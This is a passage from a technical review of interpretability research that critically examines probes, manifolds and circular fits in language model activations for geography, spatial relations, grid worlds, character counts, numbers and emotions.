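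Barenholtz made the test harder by holding out whole continents. For every set of activations and word vectors, the probe then predicted the held-out coordinates less accurately than the average of those coordinates would have, with $R^2$ between −0.94 and −0.03. Negative values are expected, because even a sensible guess based on the other continents can be thousands of kilometres off. Still, the probes clearly do not generalise to continents they were not trained on.

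The order of places within a country is a better test, because it can't be worked out from knowing only which country each place is in. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average and found that the Llama 2 7B probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.05. Replacing every Llama prediction with the average prediction for its country raised $R^2$ from 0.88 to at least 0.93, so most of the probe's variation within countries was error.

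Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from country membership, and $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less. Even a perfect map would have lost almost as much, because only 3% to 4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries. A new probe trained on the remaining activations ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore contain some information about location within countries, but the world-map probe captures little of it because almost all of its score comes from getting the country right.

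A linear fit can also recover places' coordinates from vectors made without a transformer's layers. Wikipedia2Vec learns fixed vectors from Wikipedia's text and links. On places that have their own vector in Wikipedia2Vec, those vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with about 0.90 for Llama 2 7B, but their median error was much larger, at 2,448 km against 758 km. This comparison shows how much geography the statistics of text contain. It doesn't show whether a model has a map or a list, because such statistics can produce a genuine map, as Karkada and colleagues found for US states.

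Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture a combination of the two, in which a model describes a place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several levels of detail, such as continents, countries and cities, and larger models add more points. Model behaviour also suggests that the coarse levels are better developed. In *GPSBench* (2026), which asked models to name the place at given coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.8% of the time but the right city 23.0%.

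Even a perfect linear map would not make every spatial fact linearly readable. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports linear probes that recovered the coordinates of single places with $R^2$ values of 0.97 and 0.99. A linear probe on the activations for two places predicted the distance between them with an $R^2$ of only 0.20. Distance is not a linear function of two positions. For two random points on a line, a linear probe cannot use the fact that one lies further to the right to predict how far apart they are.

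### Left, right, above and behind

Many statements about space give only a direction, such as "The cup is above the table". *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied sentences like this in Llama 3.2 3B, using 61 objects and six relations. If the model stores a small three-dimensional space, its vectors for "left" and "right" should point in opposite directions, and its vector for "above and left" should be the sum of those for "above" and "left".

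Both held closely after projection onto three principal components, but much less well in the full activations. The table gives the angle at layer 24 between one direction and the reverse of its opposite, so 0° would mean the two directions are exactly opposed.

| Pair | Full activations | Three components |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

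The angle between the sum of "above" and "right" and "diagonally above and right" was 67° in the full activations and 7° after the projection. The projected space is therefore only part of how the model represents these relations. In the full activations, "in front" and "behind" were almost unrelated.

Tehenan and colleagues then added each direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 62% of the time for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but "behind" is a single word, so this cannot explain its failure. An answer counted as a success if it contained the right word, so the added direction may have made that word more likely without moving an object in any internal space. The experiment did not vary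 the distance between objects, so its results concern only direction.

### Grids and streets

With real places, it is hard to separate a model's map from the statistics of place names. Artificial worlds avoid this problem. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on walks through a 4-by-4 grid. The squares had random two-letter names that changed in every sequence, so the model had to infer the layout each time.

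One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. By layer 7, its first two principal components formed a map of the grid, and from layer 8 a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.93. Two other models learned to give the shortest path between two squares after a walk that revealed the grid, but neither formed a clear map. In one, squares that mirrored each other across the grid's horizontal midline had nearly identical representations.

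To test when a model's map no longer depended on the individual moves, Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activations at all past direction words ("NORTH", "EAST") from a given layer onward. On loops of four or more steps, the random-walk model failed when the erasure began in early layers and succeeded every time when it began at layer 8 or later. By then the model had combined the moves into a position. The shortest-path models recovered only gradually as the erasure began later, so they still depended on the individual moves. The training regimes also differed in sequence length and in which tokens counted towards the training loss, so the type of walk may not be the only cause.

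*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger experiment on transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. The researchers averaged the activations for each intersection, then measured the share of intersections they could identify from new activations with at least 90% accuracy. The share was 99.6% in a model trained on random walks and 17.1% in a model of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths. On a random walk, the next legal turn depends on the taxi's exact location. Shortest paths are more predictable, so a model can often choose a plausible turn from the general direction of the goal.

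In the random-walk model, a linear readout predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988. An untrained network of the same design reached 0.534 for latitude. Even random weights preserve some information about the tokens in a ride, and rides through neighbouring intersections share many tokens, so the appropriate baseline is well above zero. Holding out individual intersections also leaves their neighbours in the training data.

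This model arranges its intersections more by their legal moves than by their location on the map. For 91% of intersections, the activation was closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues showed that the model uses its representations of individual intersections, but not that it uses the latitude and longitude they had read out. In its last layers, the model in the grid experiment also came to group corners, edges and central squares by the moves they allowed. A probe for position can therefore succeed at a layer where another property has more influence on the distances between activations.

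A model's coordinates may also use different units from the researcher's. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers that represent a walker at $(x, y)$ after $t$ steps by the coordinates $(x/t,\ y/t,\ \log t)$. A walker five squares east of its start has a first coordinate of 0.5 after ten steps and 0.05 after a hundred. Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted the next step equally well without such an explicit coordinate system, so the task does not require one.

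### Character counts along a curve

Some text, such as old emails, has a fixed line width. To predict the line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks reliably.

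Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a curve that twisted through six principal components, which held 95% of their variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still recovered the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which would be excellent evidence for a straight line by the standards of the place and date studies. The probe captures only the curve's projection onto one direction. If counts were evenly spread, that $R^2$ would leave a typical error of about five characters.

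There are two proposed reasons why the counts lie on a curve rather than a straight line. First, neighbouring counts need a minimum separation to stand out from noise, so fitting 150 of them on a straight line would mean either very long vectors or poor resolution. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart without long vectors. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width, and an attention head compares two activations through a dot product. If both quantities were single numbers, the product would grow with each of them and would not peak as the count neared the line width. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between matching points was at most about 0.25 in the residual stream and close to 1 after the head's rotation.

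A single such head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. One head's output was nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish all the values.

A twisting curve in the principal components is also what any smooth series tends to produce, so the shape alone says little. The interventions are more convincing. Removing the top components of the count averages from one early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In another test, the researchers took a prompt whose line was 42 characters long and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count,

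$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Making the change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The position on the curve therefore affects the model's behaviour as a character count should.

Positions on the curve become less precise as the character count rises. Ten features from a learned dictionary cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. The difference between 20 and 25 characters is therefore clearer in the activations than the difference between 120 and 125.

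### Training a model towards the ideal helix

If the shape matters, improving it should improve the behaviour. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe for the character count peaked at layer 5 with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and three principal components held 96.8% of the variance of the count averages. The points followed a rough helix, and the ideal was a perfectly regular one. Removing the three components sharply increased the line-break errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. The random directions probably held far less variance, as with the random subspaces discussed earlier, so the comparison is a weak control.

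They then trained two versions of the model, each with a small set of added weights. They trained the first on the correct line breaks. The second received no feedback on its output and was trained only to pull the average activation for each count towards the ideal helix and to control how widely the activations scattered around it. The fit in the table is the $R^2$ of a Procrustes fit to the helix over individual tokens.

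| Model | Fit to the helix | Average line-break error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 characters |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 characters |

Training on the shape alone nearly halved the error, which is strong evidence that the helix is related to counting. But the model trained on line breaks made the fewest errors, even though another model had a better helix and its own was only slightly better than the original model's.

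Copying the improved helix coordinates from either trained model into the original reduced its error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Similarly, training the model towards ideal circles raised its accuracy on calendar questions, such as "What month is four months after June?", from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying only the improved circles into the original model gave 37.3%. Training towards a shape must therefore also change activations outside the fitted subspace, and most of the benefit seems to come from these other changes. A better fit of position does not by itself measure how well the model will do the task.

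### Compressed number lines

The widening ranges for character counts are a mild case of compression, in which equal differences take up less and less room as the values grow. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured it for numbers. They gave six models numbers close to successive powers of ten, in prompts that repeat each number after an equals sign. They then projected the activations onto one principal component. If $\bar{f}_i$ is the average position of the numbers near $10^i$, they fitted

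$$\bar{f}_{i+1} - \bar{f}_i \approx \alpha\beta^i.$$

On an evenly spaced number line, each step from one power of ten to the next is ten times as long as the last, so $\beta = 10$. On a logarithmic line, all the steps are equal, so $\beta = 1$. A value below 1 means the line is more compressed than a logarithmic one. A comparison analysis used partial least squares (PLS), which uses the true numbers to choose the direction.

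| Model | Rank correlation, PCA | $\beta$, PCA | $\beta$, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

In the first five models, the principal component puts the numbers in nearly perfect order but compresses them strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B the order is poor, so its $\beta$ means little. PLS shows less compression in every model because it fits a direction to the true values, which stretches the line. In Mistral it gives a value above 10, though with a large uncertainty. The two methods also used different layers in most models, so they differ in more than the choice of direction.

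Larger numbers have more digits, so the compression could partly reflect length. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same analysis on random strings of letters with matching lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, the strings also fell into order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and a $\beta$ of 0.53 and 0.60. The principal component explained about twice as much variance for numbers as for letters, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) separated the effects of magnitude and length, and found that the logarithm of a number explained 55% to 63% of the variance in distances between activations, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. The choice of numbers may also matter, because they were already spaced logarithmically, like the durations that Tiblias and colleagues used.

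A linear probe can be accurate even when the line is compressed. A logarithm is almost straight over a short range, and over a longer range a probe can combine several components to undo the bend. The logarithmic scale that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2 would still give a straight-line $R^2$ of about 0.95 for the years 1900 to 1999. A high $R^2$ therefore does not establish that equal steps in the activations represent equal numbers of years.

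Equal steps on a logarithmic line represent equal ratios, so the point halfway between 10 and 1,000 is 100, not 505, and averaging two activations does not average the numbers. A fixed error in position also becomes a fixed percentage error in value. An upward error of a tenth of the distance between successive powers of ten turns 100 into 126 and 10,000 into 12,589. With Pythia's $\beta$ of 0.54, large numbers are even closer together, because each tenfold increase moves the point only about half as far as the one before.

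## What angle and radius measure

When the fitted shape is a circle, researchers describe a point by its angle and radius. They interpret the angle as the item's identity, such as which month or emotion it is, and often interpret the radius as its strength. Both values depend on where the centre is, and a radius can be short for reasons unrelated to strength.

### Centre, scale and noise

Suppose a projected activation has the coordinates $(x, y)$ and the centre is at $(a, b)$. Then

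$$r = \sqrt{(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2}, \qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y-b,\ x-a).$$

One possible centre is the average of the points. Another is the centre of a fitted circle, which researchers often find by algebraic least squares. This method chooses $a$, $b$ and the circle's radius $R$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \left((x_i-a)^2 + (y_i-b)^2 - R^2\right)^2.$$

Multiplying out the inner brackets turns the circle fit into an ordinary linear regression of $x^2+y^2$ on $x$ and $y$. The centre of the fitted circle coincides with the average of the points if they are spread evenly around a ring, but if they cover only an arc, the average lies closer to the arc.

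Moving the centre changes both angles and radii. Take a perfect ring of months with December at $(1, 0)$, March at $(0, 1)$ and June at $(-1, 0)$. If winter months are more common in the data, the average might lie at $(0.3, 0)$. With the centre there, December has a radius of 0.7 and June has a radius of 1.3. March's angle changes from 90° to 107°, which places it more than half a month too late in the year.

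The preceding text can shift all the points by even more than this. If they all shifted by 0.65 ring radii, the scatter that Gupta and colleagues found for a single weekday, a day's radius could fall from 1 to 0.35 without any change in its position relative to the other days.

Rescaling an axis also changes angles and radii. If the vertical axis of the month ring shrinks by half, March stays at 90° but its radius falls to 0.5. February moves from 60° to 41°, which is closer to January's original angle than to its own. This is why the plot and the circular probe gave different angles for April in the earlier example.

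Rotating the axes moves the zero point of the angle. Psychologists have argued over how to orient the axes for emotions. *There is no happiness in positive affect* compares two standard models that arrange feelings in the same way but have axes 45° apart. One model has an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and the other has an axis from sluggish to excited. Measured from these axes, an angle of 0° means "pleased" in the first model and "excited" in the second.

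Angles are also less reliable near the centre. If noise moves a point at radius $r$ by a distance $\sigma$ at right angles to its radius, the error in the angle is about $\sigma/r$ radians. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the error is about 6° at radius 1 and 29°, or roughly one month, at radius 0.2.

### Why a radius can be short

A small radius can result from text that expresses the concept weakly, as "slightly annoyed" does compared with "furious", but also from an uncertain probe, an average over different contexts or an ambiguous word.

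A least-squares probe gives short radii whenever the activations do not fully determine the angle. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the targets that are still possible, and an average of different points on a circle lies inside the circle. For the data used in the fit, the predictions are perpendicular to the residuals. If the targets $y_i$ lie on a unit circle and average to zero, then

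$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{r}_i^{\,2} = R^2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|y_i\|^2 = R^2,$$

where $R^2$ is now the fit for the cosine and sine together. The root-mean-square radius is therefore $\sqrt{R^2}$. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.64 has a typical radius of 0.8, and one with an $R^2$ of 0.25 has a typical radius of 0.5. The overall size of a probe's ring thus measures the accuracy of the probe, and only differences between items can say anything about the items.

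Averaging shortens the radius even when every individual point lies exactly on the circle. If the points are spread evenly over angles from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, their average has the radius

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

A school term from September to December covers about 120° of the year, or ±60° around its midpoint. If the activations at "the autumn term" were spread evenly over those months, their mean would have a radius of 0.83. The radius would be 0.64 for a spread of ±90° and 0 for the whole circle. The same formula gives a probe's best prediction when the probe can narrow the date down only to those four months, so we can't tell from the radius alone whether the probe is uncertain or the contexts vary.

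An ambiguous word can mix two meanings in a single activation. If "May" were an equal mixture of the month, on the ring, and the verb, at its centre, it would have the month's angle and a radius of 0.5. An equal mixture of two meanings on the ring, separated by an angle $\Delta$, has radius $\cos(\Delta/2)$. Its angle lies midway between those of the two meanings, so it may misleadingly match a third item.

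Different experiments can separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Weak expression | Vary the strength in matched sentences; the radius should change and the angle should not |
| Uncertain probe | Refit on other samples, or measure the radius in the plane of the principal components |
| Varied contexts | Measure the radius of each activation before averaging |
| Ambiguous word | Add words that settle the meaning and see whether the radius grows |

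Some evidence links intermediate positions to uncertainty. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments, and trained classifiers on the activations to separate each pair of emotions. When a model chose the wrong emotion, the activation tended to lie near the boundary between the right answer and the wrong one. Distances from these boundaries correctly predicted whether Gemma's answer was right in 77.6% of cases, compared with 69.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. For Mistral, the figures were 85.7% and 82.2%. However, the experiment measured distance from a boundary, which is not the same as radius. Some of the comments were also probably ambiguous, so the results don't distinguish uncertainty in the model from ambiguity in the text.

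The evidence that length measures strength is weaker. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured the full length of 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. Length correlated with pleasantness at 0.41 but not significantly with arousal. The shortest vectors were for "troubled", "upset", "distressed" and "bitter", and the longest included "playful" and "hysterical". Hollowell advises against reading length as intensity. The short vectors could be a result of averaging, since a story about an upset person may involve anger, grief or worry. Hollowell did not test this explanation.

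### Radius, intensity and arousal

Studies of emotion in language models usually start from a circular model of emotion in psychology. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) placed eight kinds of feeling 45° apart on the circle, including pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. According to the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*, Russell asked people to sort 28 emotion words by similarity and used the results to arrange the words. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalled first drawing the circle on a chalkboard from intuition alone.

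The horizontal axis is valence, or pleasantness, and the vertical axis is arousal, or how activated a person is. If the centre is a neutral state, the two coordinates are

$$\text{valence} = r\cos\theta, \qquad \text{arousal} = r\sin\theta.$$

The angle $\theta$ is the kind of feeling, and the radius $r$ is its intensity, or distance from neutral. Arousal is neither $\theta$ nor $r$. A person who is deeply asleep is far from neutral but has very low arousal. When asked to rate emotion words from −1 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B gave sadness a valence of −0.80 and an arousal of −0.60, and gave nervousness a valence of −0.50 and an arousal of 0.75. Sadness is therefore slightly farther from neutral than nervousness (1.00 against 0.90), although its arousal is much lower.

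Many studies blur the distinction between arousal and intensity. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) describes arousal as a measure of intensity. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, the prompts that produced Llama's ratings defined arousal as "activation/intensity" and the top of the scale as "very activated/intense". This wording could lead a model to give any strong emotion a high score. Models of emotion also differ in where they place intense feelings. Plutchik's wheel puts the most intense emotions in the middle rather than at the edge, as *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation* explains.

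If radius means intensity, emotional states should fill a disc rather than lie on a ring, because feelings of every kind can be mild or strong. On a perfect ring, every radius is equal, so radius can't indicate intensity. *Busemann energy-based attention for emotion analysis in Poincaré discs* (2026) argues for the disc based on Russell's model and its extensions.

### A plane fitted to 27 emotions

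*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* follows nearly the whole procedure of running PCA, fitting regressions and fitting a shape. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions, and averaged the last-token activations for each emotion. They subtracted the average for neutral comments, centred the 27 vectors and ran PCA. They then used ridge regressions on the component scores to predict the model's own valence and arousal ratings for the 27 emotion words. They scaled the two resulting directions to unit length, made them perpendicular, projected the emotion vectors onto them and fitted a circle.

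PC1 alone captured most of valence, but no single component correlated with arousal at more than 0.54. Combining several components gave correlations of up to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The paper reports no held-out test for these two figures. With only 27 emotions, a regression on ten components would reach a correlation of about 0.6 even for random ratings. The valence correlation is well above that, but the arousal correlation is less secure because it depends more on the additional components.

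The circle is also a less significant finding than it appears, because the regression fits the 27 vectors to the 27 ratings and the plot then shows the same vectors along the fitted directions. The researchers point out that nothing strictly guarantees a circular arrangement, since the ratings describe single words while the vectors come from whole comments. But with correlations of 0.97 and 0.87, the plot has to resemble the layout of the ratings, apart from a change of scale along each axis.

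The ratings themselves lie near a circle. An algebraic fit to the published values puts its centre at a valence of 0.04 and an arousal of 0.18. But the circle is incomplete, and a horseshoe would describe the ratings at least as well. Only sadness and disappointment have negative arousal, and no emotion lies between about 223° and 344°, where calm and sleepy states should be. The list of 27 emotions contains almost none of these states.

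The radius of this circle does not measure distance from neutral either. Centring the 27 vectors cancels the neutral baseline, and the fitted circle has its own centre. To measure intensity, the researchers would have to project neutral text onto the plane and measure distances from that point.

A better test used 44,728 English words from outside the fit. The researchers projected the model's representations of these words onto the two axes and compared the results with human ratings. At the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The valence axis generalises well, but the arousal axis explains only about 5% of the variation in human ratings. The researchers suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which isolated words leave out. That may be true, but the correlation could also be low because the arousal axis is partly tuned to the 27 emotions.

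This affects angles more than valence. If the vertical coordinate of a new word is mostly noise, its angle shows little more than whether the word is pleasant or unpleasant. Angles also depend on which ratings are used to fit the axes. When the researchers used human ratings instead, the correlation for arousal rose from 0.87 to 0.95. However, the cosine similarity between the old and new arousal axes is known only to exceed 0.65, so the two axes could be as much as 49° apart.

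### Testing the circularity score

To measure how circular the arrangement is, the researchers divided the mean distance from the fitted centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle has an infinite score. The paper gives no baseline, but simple shapes provide one. For a round Gaussian cloud, measured from its true centre, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{4-\pi}} \approx 1.91.$$

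For a filled disc of radius 1, the mean distance is 2/3 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{18}$, so the score is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$.

| Points | Circularity score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 1.91 |
| Qwen3 14B, layer 24 | 2.76 |
| Filled disc | 2.83 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 6 | 3.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 4.08 |
| Two opposite round clusters, each with a spread of 0.25 radii | 4.2 |
| Ring with a radial spread of 0.2 radii | 5.0 |

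All three models score higher than a Gaussian cloud, but Qwen3 14B scores slightly below a filled disc and Qwen3 8B only slightly above one. With 27 points drawn from a disc, the score would vary by roughly 0.45 either way by chance, so neither result is evidence of a ring. Llama's score would be unusual for a disc but not for two clusters, one of pleasant emotions and one of unpleasant ones. The score ignores angles, so it does not show whether the points go all the way around the centre.

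The comparison is also biased in the models' favour, because the benchmarks use the true centre while the published scores use a fitted one. Algebraic least squares fits the centre by minimising the variance of the squared distances, which comes close to maximising the score. The effect can be large when the points do not surround the centre. For example, the same 27 Llama ratings score about 3.8 when measured from their average and 5.7 when measured from the fitted centre.

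The choice of layer adds to the problem. The scores come from a different layer in each model, and each appears to be that model's highest. Llama's score comes from layer 5, but its published plot shows layer 31. A fair test would fit a circle to 27 random points from a disc, repeat this for as many similar layers as the model has, and keep the highest score each time.

The fitted circles have radii between 0.37 and 0.39 in all three models, which the researchers take as evidence that the models share the same geometry. But the Qwen models needed steering about seven times as strong as Llama's to change behaviour by a similar amount, so radii in activation space can't be compared directly across models.

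### Steering by angle and strength

The researchers also steered Llama in 12 directions around the plane, 30° apart, at 45 strengths. They added the steering vector at every layer and token while the model answered 130 neutral prompts, such as "Describe someone opening a letter." A separate model rated the valence and arousal of each answer from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table show the angle and distance calculated from the reported changes.

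| Steering direction | Change in valence | Change in arousal | Angle of the change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (pleasant) | +0.75 | +0.49 | 33° | 0.90 |
| 90° (activated) | about 0 | +0.50 | about 90° | 0.50 |
| 180° (unpleasant) | −0.73 | +0.22 | 163° | 0.76 |
| 270° (calm) | about 0 | −0.16 | about 270° | 0.16 |

Steering towards pleasantness or unpleasantness clearly worked. But steering at 0° raised arousal almost as much as steering at 90° did, so the angle of the steering vector did not match the angle of the resulting change in the answers. At equal strength, the answers also moved more than five times as far towards pleasantness as towards calm, so a circle in the activations does not map to a circle in the text.

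The researchers attribute the extra arousal to language itself, because people tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. Damage to the text may also contribute. Steering along the arousal axis changed how often the model refused requests, but at the greatest strength, 29% to 71% of its responses in those tests were no longer normal text. Steering towards unpleasantness raised that share to 84% to 94%.

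### Does the arousal axis replicate?

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found axes for valence and arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onward to get one vector per emotion. After subtracting the overall mean and removing neutral variation, they ran PCA on the 171 vectors. PC1 explained about 27% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of pleasure at 0.81. PC2 explained about 14% and correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Because PCA doesn't use the ratings, these correlations are better evidence for the two axes than those from the regression.

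Hollowell repeated the analysis in September 2026 with new stories from the same Claude model and activations from Gemma 2 27B, which had no training as an assistant. PC1 and PC2 explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance. PC1 had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of valence, and PC2 had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of arousal. Because only 45 emotions had ratings, the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both intervals include the correlations for Claude.

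Despite the close match, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the result depends on the number of emotions and on the layer. When Hollowell reran the PCA on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal aligned best with a component other than PC2 in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This would explain why no single component captured arousal well in the study with 27 emotions. Before layer 27 of 46, arousal aligned best with PC1 or PC3, and its correlation with PC2 changed sign several times.

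PC3 explained 11.6% of the variance, nearly as much as PC2, so the two can easily mix. Combining them raised the correlation with arousal from 0.67 to 0.75 at the main layer. An emotion's angle in the plane of PC1 and PC2 therefore leaves out part of its arousal, and it can change with the choice of emotions even if the activations stay the same. PC1 also has twice the variance of PC2, so an emotion one standard deviation above average on both components lies at 35° on the plot, not 45°.

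Hollowell also ran the procedure on the model's fixed token embeddings, before any layer had processed the stories. Valence correlated with PC1 at 0.48, and arousal with PC2 at only 0.18. So much of the valence axis may come from the words in the stories, but Gemma's layers seem to contribute most of the arousal axis.

The stories also affect the results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (June 2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues had two models, Apertus 8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They ran both models on both sets of stories. The table compares these models' best correlations from any layer with the results for the larger models at one fixed depth.

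| Model | Author of the stories | Valence, PC1 | Arousal, PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus 8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Valence was strong with both sets of stories. In both models, arousal was at least twice as strong with Gemma's stories as with the other set, so the difference comes from the text rather than a match between a model and its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more physical signs of arousal, but did not check. Nine stories per emotion also leave far more noise than 1,200, and this noise would most affect a component with little variance.

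Even the valence axis can rotate between layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation between PC1 and valence fell sharply around layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed. Researchers therefore cannot assume that an angle measured at one layer applies at another.

Two other studies support the general finding that emotions have stable directions, though their results could hold without the emotions forming a ring. Reichman and colleagues compared the directions of emotions in artificial sentences with those in eight real datasets covering five languages. The average cosine similarity was between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the model, or angles of about 33° to 22° in the full activation space. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found gradients of valence and arousal in sparse-autoencoder features for 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese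 words. Its projection method can use labels, so these gradients are weaker evidence than an axis from plain PCA.

### A ring or a V

Choi and Weber found a V shape instead. They measured how accurately a classifier could separate each pair of emotions and treated that accuracy as a distance. When they used these distances to plot the emotions in two dimensions, neutral lay near the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. They link this shape to more recent work in psychology, in which arousal rises with the strength of a feeling, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

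The layout matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than shuffled labels did in 36 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral 7B's 32. This supports a relation to the two axes, but either a V or a ring could produce this result. More direct evidence for the V comes from reducing the emotions to a single line. Distances measured along the arrangement preserved which emotions were neighbours better than straight-line distances did, as one would expect if the method had unrolled a bent curve. This advantage almost disappeared with two or more dimensions.

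When the data form a V, the centre of a fitted circle has no natural meaning. It lies between the two arms, above the neutral point, so neutral text has a substantial radius even though it expresses no emotion. Distance from the tip of the V would measure intensity better. Intensity and arousal are hard to separate in these data because they rise together along both arms of the V. Calm, strongly pleasant states would separate them, but the labelled emotions include few such states.

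In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) tested the ring more directly with 12 emotions spaced 30° apart. They compared similarities between text representations with a distance that counts steps around the circle and adds a fixed amount for any change between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. The correlations were 0.57 and 0.52 in two models built for comparing texts, but only 0.22 in Llama 3.2 3B. Some of this agreement could come from the split between pleasant and unpleasant alone.

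They then added one layer to Llama and trained only that layer, in different ways. Training it on the circle raised the correlation to 0.73. But the emotion clusters scored only 0.58 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 when they trained the same kind of layer just to separate the emotions. Twelve emotions evenly spaced on a circle are only 30° from their neighbours, whereas in a space with enough dimensions all twelve can be at right angles to one another. The need to tell many emotions apart therefore works against arranging them in a ring.

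## Whether the model computes with the mapped subspace

A circular fit for the months can support claims of different strength. The weakest is that a regression can predict the month from the activations. A stronger claim is that moving an activation around the circle changes the model's answer. The strongest is that the model's algorithm uses the circle, for example by rotating 120° to find the month four months after January.

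Finding a geometric structure in a model's activations does not show that the model computes with it. Engels and colleagues found ordered rings of weekdays and months in GPT-2, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about weekdays and 10 of 144 about months. Guessing would give about 7 and 12.

### Setting the day on the ring

To test whether a ring affects the answer, Engels and colleagues needed models that could do the task, so they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting day or month and every step up to a full cycle. Mistral got 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143 right. Both models failed on plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

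The intervention changes the starting day at its own token. After fitting a circular probe $P$ to the first five principal components $U_5$, the researchers replaced the activation with

$$x^{*} = \bar{x} + U_5 P^{+}\left(c(\alpha') - P\,U_5^\top \bar{x}\right),$$

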